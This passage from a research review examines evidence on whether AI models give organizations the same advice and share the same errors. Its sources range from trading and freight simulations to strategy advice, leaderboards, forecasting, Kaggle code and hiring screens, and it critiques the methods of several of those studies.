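If that holds more widely, organizations that switch to the best model from a different company gain little independence. The evidence is limited, since all 21 pairs come from the same seven models. The scenarios varied in price trends and analysts' opinions, and a sensible trader might respond to both. More capable models may agree partly because they all interpret the analysts' opinions correctly, so some of the measured agreement could reflect shared good judgment.

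*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) looks more directly at collapse. It gave three companies' models 108 snapshots of a market, some calm and some in the middle of a crash, and asked each model three times whether to buy, sell or hold. All three responded to a bad headline by selling everything they held.

The models responded differently to falling prices. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna never traded without a headline, while DeepSeek's model often sold after large falls if it was already losing money, doing so in 89 percent of cases after a 6 percent drop. A model like Luna can start a crash but can't make it worse, because it ignores prices. Luna agents alone might therefore sell once and stop, but if DeepSeek agents were in the same market, they could react to the falling price by selling too, which would deepen the crash. Adding a different model doesn't protect the market if that model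 shares the first one's weakness and has another of its own.

Exposure to a hoax during training gave little protection either. Google's Gemini did not act on a false tweet from 2013, apparently because it had memorized the episode in training. When the researchers changed one name in the tweet, Gemini sold in 96 percent of decisions.

### Shippers who want the same carrier

Organizations may stop agreeing even if they all start with the same preference. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* simulates 50 AI agents that each choose among 20 trucking companies to carry one load a day for 30 days. Each agent names three companies in order of preference. The load goes to the first one with room, and if all three are full, it stays behind. Companies raise their prices when they have to turn customers away.

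On the first day, the agents had no earlier choices to copy. When they used GPT and saw all 20 companies, the most popular company still attracted between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices. In a market with the same 20 companies, agents using Claude and agents using Gemini had the same favorite.

The market then undid much of this agreement. The three most popular companies' share of first choices fell from 79 percent on the first day to about 42 percent by the end of the month, compared with 18 percent if agents had chosen at random. In one run, the favorite's share fell from 74 to about 12 percent. This happened mainly because the companies had limited capacity. Agents whose loads the favorite refused had to go elsewhere, and some tried newcomers with no customer ratings. When the researchers made prices adjust much more slowly, the favorite lost customers more slowly but ended up with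 nearly the same share. The adjustment raised the average price shippers paid from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit and halved their net benefit.

The platform's design mattered more than the choice of model. Telling agents how much room each company had left that day reduced the top three companies' final share from 46 to 29 percent and doubled the shippers' net benefit, because agents avoided full companies from the start. Dividing the shippers among GPT, Claude and Gemini lowered the share only to 41 percent, and with five runs that difference could easily be due to chance. When agents could see more than about ten companies, choices became much more concentrated under GPT and Gemini, but Claude's stayed spread out however long the list was.

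The closest thing to a joint breakdown came in a comparison without an AI model, where the researchers gave all 50 shippers one fixed formula for ranking the companies. When every shipper could see all 20 companies, only 23 percent of loads were delivered, compared with about 90 percent under the AI models. Fifty loads averaging 16 tons come to 800 tons a day, but the largest company can carry only 70 tons, so any three companies can carry at most 210. If every shipper names the same three, about three-quarters of the freight can't be delivered. The AI agents had the same favorite on the first day, but their priorities and other choices differed enough to avoid this.

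Real shippers would probably differ more than the simulated ones, which all received the same instructions apart from a stated priority such as low cost or reliability. The researchers therefore treat first-day agreement as an upper limit. The agents can all choose a company that is too full, but the simulation leaves out the most worrying shared mistake, which is choosing a company that later fails to deliver. A company's reliability in this market affects its reviews but never whether it delivers.

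## Experiments on whether AI systems give everyone the same advice

To find out how similar real AI advice is, researchers have to question real AI systems many times and compare the answers, because in a simulation they can decide the similarity themselves.

Good advice should be the same for two organizations in the same position. Similar advice is more worrying when the organizations' circumstances differ, or when separately built AI systems recommend the same bad practice. Few experiments have tested for similarity using the kind of question a hospital or firm would ask. Most use exam questions, metaphors or word games, which make similarity easier to measure but are only analogies for organizational advice.

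### Strategic advice

The closest evidence comes from business strategy. In the Harvard Business Review article *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) asked seven large language models (LLMs), including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to make seven strategic choices. Each was between two options, such as competing on low costs or on a distinctive product. They ran each choice 50 times on each model.

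The models favored the same side on most of the choices. Nearly all of them preferred distinctive products over low costs, using technology to support workers over replacing them, and long-term results over short-term ones. They split only on whether to explore new markets or make the most of existing ones. Romasanta and colleagues call such advice "trendslop" because it favors whatever sounds good in current business writing.

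*Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a test of whether ChatGPT chooses different strategies in different situations, as the researchers expected of a model that weighed the details of each one. In more than 15,000 trials, they varied the organization's circumstances, with examples from banking, healthcare, technology startups and nonprofits. On average, adding context changed the share of answers that favored ChatGPT's usual option by only 11 percent, and sometimes the share went up. If a model recommends an option 95 times in 100, a drop of that size still leaves about 84 recommendations, so a hospital and a startup would usually get the same answer.

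In more than 15,000 further trials, Romasanta and colleagues varied the prompt, for example by asking for pros and cons or promising a reward. This changed the answers by less than 2 percent on two of the seven choices (whether to pursue low costs or distinctive products, and whether to replace workers or support them). On the other five, it changed the answers by 22 percent on average, mostly because of the order of the options. Reversing the order made the usual answer 19 percent less likely.

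Some of the apparent agreement on those five choices may therefore reflect the order of the options rather than a preference for particular strategies. Managers who type the options in different orders might also get different advice, so their practices would stay varied, but for no good reason. If they all used software that lists the options in a fixed order, even that variation would disappear.

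The experiment shows that the advice is similar, but not that it is bad. It also doesn't show that people would give more varied advice, because Romasanta and colleagues report no comparison with managers or consultants. They point out that Walmart and Costco succeeded through low costs, so a distinctive product isn't always the better choice. But a short description of a company may not include enough information to tell which option suits it. The format also forced a choice between the two options. When ChatGPT could answer freely, it often recommended doing both, which the researchers think is likely to fail because the options require conflicting abilities.

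*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) found a different bias in a more detailed test. The researchers had 34 models run a fictional battery company in a simulation that business schools use for teaching. Over eight simulated years, the player divides a research budget between an established battery, which brings in about 80 percent of revenue at the start, and a new technology that needs years of investment before it pays off. Sales of the established battery fall from around the fourth year. The best results usually come from keeping the old business profitable while investing early in the new one. The researchers disguised the names of the company and its products so that models could not recall published solutions.

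Several models from late 2024 and early 2025 beat the average score of 249 MBA students. Later models from three companies, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, did worse than the students, partly because they invested too much in the established battery. GPT-5 and some of its rivals made high profits over the years they survived but earned very little from the new technology. Their strategy resembles the hospitals' 5-day stock rule, which also works well until conditions change.

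These findings contrast with Romasanta and colleagues' results. ChatGPT favored exploring new markets and thinking long term when they asked it to choose in general terms, but GPT-5 neglected the new technology when it had a budget to spend. A model's general preferences may therefore be a poor guide to what it will recommend in a particular case, which makes it harder to predict what weakness its users might share.

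Allen and McDonald measured how well each model did but not how often different models made the same decisions. They used only one simulation, and the students were taking a course about when to invest in new technologies, which probably helped them. Results also changed within months as companies released new models, so later models may not share the bias of 2025's models.

### Agreement on wrong answers

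Exam questions have an answer key, so researchers can separate shared mistakes from shared knowledge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) did this for more than 350 models. Most of the data came from two leaderboards, which are public rankings of models by test score. On Stanford's leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the leaderboard from the company Hugging Face, most questions had ten options. When two models were both wrong there, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 12.7 percent for random choices.

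Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, which fits what Ross and colleagues found among AI traders. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion by comparing the overlap in two models' mistakes with the overlap their accuracy would predict.

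Kim and colleagues also tested résumé screening, a task that organizations do use AI for. They had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They then simulated firms that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. With 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview from any of them. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. Shared errors may not account for the whole difference, because even independent experts would all reject an applicant who plainly didn't suit the job.

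When every model misses a question, the test may be at fault. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models missed. On seven of those questions, at least 36 models gave the same answer, and the study traced some of this agreement to flaws in the test.

### Adjusting for difficulty

Models may also fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose two models each answer 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, with a 90 percent chance of getting each easy question right and a 30 percent chance for each hard one. Within each type, whether one model answers correctly doesn't affect the other's chance of doing so.

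Each model is right 60 percent of the time overall. Both are wrong on 1 percent of the easy questions and 49 percent of the hard ones, or 25 percent overall. A researcher who knew only the models' overall accuracy would expect both to be wrong on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of the questions.

| | Both wrong | Both right or both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from overall accuracy | 16% | 52% |
| Actual result | 25% | 70% |
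| Expected after allowing for difficulty | 25% | 70% |

The models look like a monoculture if the researcher compares the actual result with the first row, but they agree no more than expected once the researcher allows for difficulty.

The same reasoning applies to which wrong answer the models choose. Suppose a question has one tempting wrong answer, which models pick 75 percent of the time when they err, and two others, which they pick 12.5 percent of the time each. If two models both err and choose independently, they will pick the same wrong answer with probability 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² ≈ 0.59. Kim and colleagues found almost exactly this rate of agreement on Stanford's leaderboard.

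Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this objection to the two leaderboards. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which

probability of a correct response = Φ(a × ability + d)

Ability is a property of the model, and d is higher for easier items. The number a measures how sharply an item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result to a probability. Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, so their method could also account for tempting wrong answers. After this adjustment, the correlations between models shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative.

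Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, found much the same in a larger set of questions. On Goel and colleagues' measure, the median agreement between two models was 0.498, but the median correlation after adjusting for difficulty was −0.018. The two figures are on different scales, and only about 4 percent of model pairs had answered enough questions in common to be included. In a new test of ten AI services, a small positive correlation remained. Other researchers can't yet check all of this because Zinner has published summaries but not all the individual responses.

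Jo and colleagues caution against concluding that the models are independent. Their method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, which can hide a real monoculture. Suppose the data cover only two models, which always give identical answers. Every question then looks either very easy, because both got it right, or very hard, because both got it wrong, so difficulty seems to explain all their agreement. A third model that answers some of the "hard" questions correctly would show that the first two share a weakness.

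Jo and colleagues observed this effect on Stanford's leaderboard. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, those models seemed almost unrelated, but correlations among them appeared as the team added other companies' models. The team also proved that a sufficiently flexible description of the questions and models can explain away any pattern of agreement, so researchers have to decide in advance what to count as difficulty.

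Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists on Hugging Face's leaderboard. The models there formed two groups that seemed to reflect who had developed them, and neither accuracy nor skill in particular subjects explained the division. The researchers draw no such conclusion about Stanford's leaderboard, the source of the 60 percent figure, because its models may not be varied enough to show whether monoculture exists.

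Joint errors harm the hospitals whatever their cause, but the cause affects how much using different systems would help. In the example with easy and hard questions, two hospitals that share one model are both wrong 40 percent of the time. If each uses a different model, the figure falls to 25 percent, which is still above the 16 percent expected if the models' errors were independent.

Otherwise independent models can also fail together when they receive the same bad input. In one of Zinner's experiments, severely conflicting instructions made joint failures 4.3 times as common. This stress test did not measure how often real users give AI systems such instructions.

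### Open-ended questions

Organizations rarely ask for advice in multiple-choice form. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot and put 100 of them to more than 70 models. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers converted the answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar content, and gave each pair of answers a similarity score of at most 1.

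When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Some models wrote identical sentences. For example, two models from one company produced the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

Answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a matched comparison. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually some vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compares answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues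 had found that 61 percent of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. The models therefore converge, but by less than the original comparison suggested.

The two teams also disagree about the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues found that metaphors about time fell into two visible groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors from 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5 percent, a weaver in 13.6 percent and a long list of rarer comparisons. The second description is more accurate, but the metaphors still seem to vary little. Neither team had human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, but suspected that AI had written most of them.

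Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether rewording the prompt would produce more variety. Telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery made the embeddings more varied, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoided embeddings by asking for one-word answers. It put 96 prompts to 105 models, including models current in autumn 2026, usually eight times each. The models answered "oak" 95 percent of the time when asked to name a tree, and "serendipity" 46 percent of the time when they could pick any word. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer accounted for at least 80 percent of all answers.

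Parikh compared the models' answers in 20 categories with those from an earlier study of US undergraduates. The most common answer accounted for 69 percent of the models' answers on average, but only 36 percent of the students' first answers. For trees, 31 percent of the students said "oak". The comparison is imperfect because the students were listing as many examples as they could, the study dates from around 2004, and each model answered several times. But the gap was no smaller when Parikh gave each model one vote per category in 14 of the categories, at 75 percent against 34 percent.

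Models that avoided the most common answer often agreed on the second choice. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, it was mustard 91 percent of the time. In a smaller test with 44 models, a request for an unusual fruit produced durian 44 percent of the time. Reasoning before answering didn't help. Of the 25 models in which Parikh could switch it off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. Choosing a stock rule is very different from naming a fruit, but managers who ask an AI for something unconventional might likewise all get the same suggestion.

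Peer review is more like advice, because a reviewer has to judge a particular case. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Human reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.47, while GPT-5.1's reviews averaged 0.65. The AI reviewers often used the same phrases for papers with very different content. This resembles ChatGPT's tendency to recommend one strategy to very different companies, though reviews can share phrases and still reach different judgments.

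### Where the sameness begins

If the sameness comes from a late stage of training, developers may be able to change it fairly easily. Developers first train a base model to predict text in a very large collection of writing. They then use instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of questions and good answers, and usually adjust the model further by rewarding responses they prefer.

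In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) found that models' answers were already very similar after instruction tuning, before any later adjustments. To check whether the tuning had caused this, they trained a base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors was about time or mentioned a river, but the model still favored comparing time to a river.

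Fortier and colleagues then added an example that compared time to a sandwich. The model didn't adopt the comparison, and 48 percent of its metaphors about time still used a river. They had to repeat the sandwich example five to seven times before the model adopted it, but a single extra example with a river made river metaphors more common. They conclude that instruction tuning reveals and strengthens preferences that the base model already has.

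Parikh found a similar pattern in three families of models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. Instruction tuning moved the models furthest toward the common answers. But when Parikh compared the most popular answers in each category, the base models already gave the highest probability to the top answer in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent expected by chance.

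These results may help explain why AI systems from different companies give similar answers, since the companies probably train their base models on much of the same text. But they don't mean that a model repeats whatever is most common in that text. In Parikh's census, the winning answer was the most frequent candidate word in only 14 of 96 categories, and Fortier and colleagues found that frequency alone couldn't predict the metaphor a model used most often.

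Romasanta and colleagues attribute the models' preferences in strategic advice to the popularity and pleasant associations of certain business ideas in online writing. This explanation is plausible, but their trials didn't test it. Counting how often a practice appears online may not show which practice an AI will recommend.

### Different recommendations, similar omissions

Companies also ask AI systems which products to buy. In *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), Jack, Lehman and colleagues, who work at a marketing firm, compared recommendations from OpenAI and Anthropic models that could search the web. They used 215 prompts and measured overlap by dividing the number of brands that both providers recommended by the number that at least one recommended. For example, if each provider recommended ten brands and five brands appeared on both lists, the overlap would be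 5/15, or 0.33.

The average overlap between recommendations from different providers was 0.35, compared with 0.50 to 0.61 when the researchers repeated a prompt with the same model. Changing providers therefore altered the recommendations more than repeating the prompt did. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that all AI systems give the same advice.

Jack and colleagues then examined 7,763 cases in which neither provider recommended a particular brand that was relevant to the request. In 95.1 percent of them, the brand dropped out at the same stage with both providers. It was nearly always missing from both the search records and the answer. Jack and colleagues see this as evidence that AI systems overlook the same things even when their recommendations differ.

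The figure is less impressive than it looks because both providers missed brands in this way so often that they would have matched 93.0 percent of the time by chance. Among the 450 cases in which at least one provider had found or mentioned the brand, they matched only 14.9 percent of the time. Any short list from a large market also has to omit most brands, and because the analysis starts with brands that both providers left out, it can't show whether they leave out the same brands more often than chance would predict.

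Agreement was higher for obscure brands, at 99.6 percent for small regional companies compared with 81 percent for market leaders. If the same holds for organizational practices, AI systems might differ in which well-known options they recommend but all omit a little-known one that would suit a particular hospital better.

### When it pays to be different

Organizations sometimes benefit from making different choices, as when hospitals need to avoid all calling the same backup supplier. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can do this. People and 16 models received open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. Some participants earned a reward for any valid answer, some for matching another participant's answer, and some for giving a different one.

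Without any incentive to match or differ, each model agreed with a separate copy of itself much more often than people agreed with each other. When participants were rewarded for matching, copies of a model agreed 72 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for people. When they were rewarded for differing, copies still agreed 27 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for people. Choosing at random would produce roughly these last two rates if the models had about four answers to choose from and people had about 25.

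The models could produce enough valid answers, and their written reasoning often identified the right approach, choosing something obscure. But two copies that reason the same way can easily arrive at the same obscure choice. Pairs of different models agreed less often, but still more often than people. Making the models' output more random also reduced agreement, but even at extreme settings they agreed more often than people did. The models did better when Ballestero and colleagues told them to list many answers and pick one at random.

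Naming a city is very different from choosing a supplier, and hospitals can talk to one another, which the participants couldn't. But the game was easier than real life in one respect, because the instructions made clear that answering differently from the others would be rewarded. A pharmacy manager who asks an AI for a backup supplier may not think to mention that 99 other hospitals are asking the same question.

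## What happens when people and organizations use AI advice

Uptake of AI advice, the second of the four conditions, is hard to study. Researchers can ask an AI the same question thousands of times, but they rarely see what a manager decided after reading the answer. The most detailed evidence comes from individuals, such as forecasters, programmers and job applicants. Evidence about whole organizations mostly shows that they have AI or use it to write.

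### Writing with AI and choosing with AI

A pharmacy manager who has decided to hold 30 days' supply of a drug might ask an AI to write the policy document. The document may read like other hospitals' documents, but the hospital still holds 30 days' supply. If the manager instead asks how much to hold and accepts the answer, the AI has changed how much the hospital holds. Asking for a draft policy can have the same effect if the manager doesn't give a number, because the AI may fill in 5 days and the manager may leave it unchanged.

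AI use is easier to detect in writing than in decisions about policy. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimated that the AI-assisted share of United Nations press releases rose from 3.1 percent in early 2023 to 13.7 percent by the third quarter of 2024. The share reached about 20 percent for UN teams in Latin America and the Caribbean. These figures don't show whether any UN official asked an AI what policy to recommend.

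Organizations that buy an AI system don't necessarily rely on it. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which uses data on ChatGPT's business customers, stresses that firms with access still have to find worthwhile uses, persuade staff to adopt them and fit them into existing work. The earliest adopters among US public companies were larger and more highly valued than average, and had more of their value in intangible assets. If large hospitals also adopt first, small hospitals could end up following AI advice they never asked for, because they may copy large ones as small US cities copied their larger neighbors' smoking rules.

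### Forecasters on Metaculus

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested whether AI systems make the same forecasting errors and whether those errors spread to people. It used Metaculus, a website that combines people's estimates of the probability of future events into a community forecast.

Spiro gave 568 yes-or-no questions with known answers to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each error was the model's probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The average correlation between pairs of models' errors was 0.77. This average hardly changed when Spiro removed 154 questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models are close to being a single adviser.

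The correlation overstates how much the models have in common, because all forecasts of an event share its outcome. Suppose half of a set of events happen, and two people who know nothing toss separate coins to choose between forecasts of 30 and 70 percent. Their forecasts are independent, but both are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each person's forecasts have a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between their errors is

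0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86

which is higher than the models' correlation. Spiro compares 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from a 2014 paper, published before Metaculus existed. A fairer comparison would use individual people's forecasts on the same questions. Better evidence of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

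To see whether people had absorbed the models' errors, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022. The analysis compared the last community forecast before November 1 with the first one after February 1, 2023, using the equation

change in forecast = a + b × (outcome − old forecast) + c × (AI forecast − old forecast)

The number b measures how far forecasts moved toward the truth as news arrived, and c measures any further movement toward the AI. Community forecasts did move in the AI's direction, but movement toward the truth explained nearly all of it. The estimate of c was 0.023, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.027 to 0.073. If the AI's forecast was 10 percentage points above the community's, the community moved about an extra 0.2 points toward it, though anything from 0.3 points away to 0.7 points closer would fit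 the data. Spiro calculated that the test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect this small.

The timing is a bigger problem, because ChatGPT had been public for about two months at the time of the second reading and the AI forecasts came from later models. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, so nobody could have consulted it in early 2023. Metaculus users also had little reason to defer to these models, since the community's average squared error was 0.084, against 0.161 for the best of the three. The community forecast is a kind of median, which barely moves if only a few people copy an AI. The study therefore provides very little evidence about uptake today.

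Spiro also compared the errors by topic. Before ChatGPT, people and models overestimated the same kinds of events, with a correlation of 0.87 across topics. Afterward, the correlation was −0.28. With only five topics, the change could easily be due to chance. Spiro interprets the earlier resemblance as a result of the models learning human biases from human writing. If so, an AI might make existing mistakes harder to correct, because a manager who already believed that 5 days' supply was enough would hear the same from the AI.

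### Programmers on Kaggle

Kaggle hosts contests in which people write programs to make predictions from data. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined 61,565 public entries to 285 of these contests between 2019 and mid-2026, a period that includes years of routine AI use.

Programmers often set a random seed, an arbitrary number that lets others reproduce a program's random steps, and their choices became much more uniform after ChatGPT came out. Many already used 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among entries that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42 percent at ChatGPT's release to 91.9 percent in May 2026. At its earlier rate of growth, the share would have reached only about 56 percent.

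Burtch then measured similarity between whole programs in two ways, after removing comments and hiding the seeds. The first counts the words and word pairs in the code and gives more weight to rare ones, so programs with the same variable names score as similar. The second uses embeddings from a model trained to place programs close together when they do similar things, even if their wording differs. As a check, Burtch wrote test programs that combined five prediction methods with five naming styles. The embeddings grouped them mainly by prediction method, and the word counts grouped them mainly by naming style.

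Within each contest, the wording of entries grew more alike after ChatGPT's release. The average distance between two programs fell by 0.0017 a month from about 0.78, a total drop of roughly 9 percent by mid-2026. People who had competed before ChatGPT also became more alike in wording, so new participants don't explain the change. Burtch found no significant convergence in approach.

That second result is somewhat uncertain, because the confidence interval for approach includes a fall as fast as the one in wording. Stronger support comes from a different measure, which estimates how many independent ways the programs in a contest differ from one another. This number fell for wording but not for approach, and the interval for approach excludes a fall of similar size. However, in contests with more AI-written comments, entries were more alike in both wording and approach, though the link with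 approach was about half as strong.

Burtch argues that people become alike in the choices they leave to the AI. Variable names and the code for loading data and drawing charts converged most, while the choice of machine-learning algorithm did not. A contestant might tell the AI which algorithm to use without mentioning variable names.

Experiments on creative ideas fit this explanation. According to Penn Today, Christian Terwiesch, Gideon Nave and Lennart Meincke reanalyzed experiments in which some participants used ChatGPT to come up with ideas. Only 6 percent of the ideas produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100 percent of those produced without it. The participants who used ChatGPT left it the part of the task that mattered, coming up with ideas, just as a pharmacy manager who asks an AI how much stock to hold leaves it the choice of quantity.

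Kaggle may also preserve variety better than most workplaces, because it rewards contestants for beating one another and quickly shows them how well they are doing. Burtch expects more convergence in routine work. Contestants choose which programs to publish, so the public ones may not be typical.

Neither measure of similarity shows whether programs share a hidden weakness, but Kaggle's scoring offers some evidence. Contestants see their scores on one part of the test data during the contest, but the final ranking depends on a second part they can't see. Scores dropped more from the first part to the second in contests with more similar entries. Contestants may have been making the same mistake, fitting their programs too closely to the first part. Burtch treats this only as an association, since contests also differ in other ways, such as the difficulty of the data.

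### People whom every system fails

Researchers have also studied how shared errors affect individuals. Hedden and Raghavan retell Kathleen Creel's account of Kyle Behm, who was rejected by one employer after another. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to mark him down for a mental health condition. This kind of correlated failure differs from the hospitals' shortage because many organizations fail the same person, though not necessarily at the same time.

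*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) measured how often competing commercial AI systems failed on the same inputs from 2020 to 2022. It compared three products for each of three tasks: recognizing spoken commands, reading emotions in faces and judging whether a text was positive. On one set of recordings, Microsoft's product was wrong 21.7 percent of the time, IBM's 25.9 percent and Google's 47.2 percent. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7 percent of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9 percent. Joint failures were also more common than independence would predict in each of the other ten datasets.

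Improving one product did little for the people whom all three had failed. When a product became noticeably more accurate from one year to the next, cases that both competitors had also got wrong made up 27 percent of the cases it could have corrected, but only 10 percent of those it did correct.

The products may have failed together just because some cases are hard, an objection that Jo and colleagues later raised about exam questions. Toups and colleagues argue that what counts as hard depends on who is judging, and report that they had no trouble labeling a sample of the faces that every product got wrong. Even so, the results are weak evidence that the products copied a common flaw. The researchers also tested stored examples rather than following customers from one product to another.

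People also make the same mistakes as each other. In a test on photographs of skin conditions, dermatologists' results were more uniform than those of the AI models, so replacing varied models with human experts would not necessarily have reduced shared errors. The models' results were more uniform on darker skin than on lighter skin, but the doctors' were not.

The products in that study predate ChatGPT. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt. It found real similarity between models but few cases in which a person had no way to get a different result. Even a single model gave somewhat different predictions when the prompt was reworded. The two studies needn't conflict, because a person who gets a wrong result from all three products has many more chances with 50 models. In practice, though,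 a person may encounter only a few of them.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, come closest to observing a shared adviser in use. They obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and the software recommended some applicants based on how they played. Each employer's model was trained on data from at least 50 of its own staff, so the models usually differed. But 12 of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days.

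Of the people who applied for four positions, the software rejected 10 percent from all four, and of those who applied for ten, it rejected 4 percent from all ten. If the rejections had been independent, at the average rate of 41.8 percent, these figures would have been about 3 percent and 0.02 percent. Applying for different positions might have helped some of these people. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 of the models.

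Some of the gap may reflect applicants who suit few jobs. Bommasani and colleagues argue against this using an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies and the rejections looked independent. But those researchers had made the résumés about equally appealing, so the companies had little reason to reject the same ones. The experiment therefore can't show how often companies without a shared adviser reject the same real people.

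The records also include only the recommendations, not the recruiters' final decisions. Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection because each position attracted about 2,400 applications, too many for recruiters to read. They cite research in which recruiters with fewer applications shortlisted 18 to 31 percent of the candidates ranked in the bottom half. How often people follow advice may therefore depend partly on how much time they have to check it. A manager who sets one stock rule a year has more time to check than a recruiter with thousands of applications, though perhaps less expertise.

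Hedden and Raghavan question how much it matters who passes screening, as opposed to who gets the job. The final hiring decision is also the right measure of whether employers follow AI advice.

### Firms before and after adopting AI

Studies of firms get closer to organizational choices, but they measure other effects of AI. In *AI and Productivity*, Acharya, Shao and Xu compared firms' patents before and after the firms installed AI products, with non-adopters as the comparison group. Adopters went on to patent more. A larger share of their patents built on technology they already had, yet the patents were also more original and drew on a wider range of fields. Each firm's inventions may have become more varied, but different firms' inventions could still have become more alike, for example if every adopter branched out into the same new field.

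Some evidence suggests that AI reduces imitation. *Generative AI May Reduce Corporate Herd Behavior*, an article on an investment website, describes research by Yongxiang Wang, Zhanhong Wu and Jun Zhang published in March 2026. They found that Chinese firms that adopted generative AI imitated other firms less in their investment decisions, especially private firms and those in high-tech industries. The proposed reason is that a firm that can analyze more information itself has less need to watch its competitors.

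This result is the most direct evidence against the idea that AI makes organizations more alike. But AI may not be the cause of the firms' independence, because well-managed firms may both adopt AI early and invest independently. The result could also change as adoption spreads. A firm that follows an AI while its competitors follow one another will look independent, but if they all later follow similar AIs, they could form a new herd.

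### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Researchers can avoid some of these problems when an outside event cuts off access to AI. On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had been making people's work more alike, Italians' work should have become more varied relative to work elsewhere during the ban.

The studies of the ban measured value and output instead. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian firms more exposed to the technology lost about 9 percent in market value relative to less exposed ones. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated that software developers' productivity in Italy fell by 8.7 percent immediately after the ban. These findings suggest that investors and developers valued ChatGPT, but they don't show that it made its users more alike.

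The ban was also an imperfect experiment because people could still use AI. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that output fell only briefly because users got around the block. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that developers could also keep using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. Researchers could still compare the code that Italians wrote before and during the ban. They would be less likely to find any change in organizations' policies, because few managers rewrite those within weeks.

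### How to measure convergence in practices

No published study appears to have measured whether organizations that take advice from the same AI end up with more similar practices. Researchers would need to record the practices themselves, because Burtch's results show that wording can converge much more than substance. For hospitals, they could use pharmacy records to compare how many days' supply of various drugs each one held.

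The researchers could then compare pairs of hospitals. In the hypothetical case of 100 hospitals with varied stocks, two hospitals picked at random differ by about 23 days' supply on average. Suppose that after a year the average difference has fallen to 10 days between hospitals that use the same AI, and to 19 days between hospitals that use none, perhaps because storage costs have risen for everyone. The AI would account for about 9 days of the 13-day fall. The researchers could also compare pairs that use different AIs to see whether switching AI suppliers preserves any variety.

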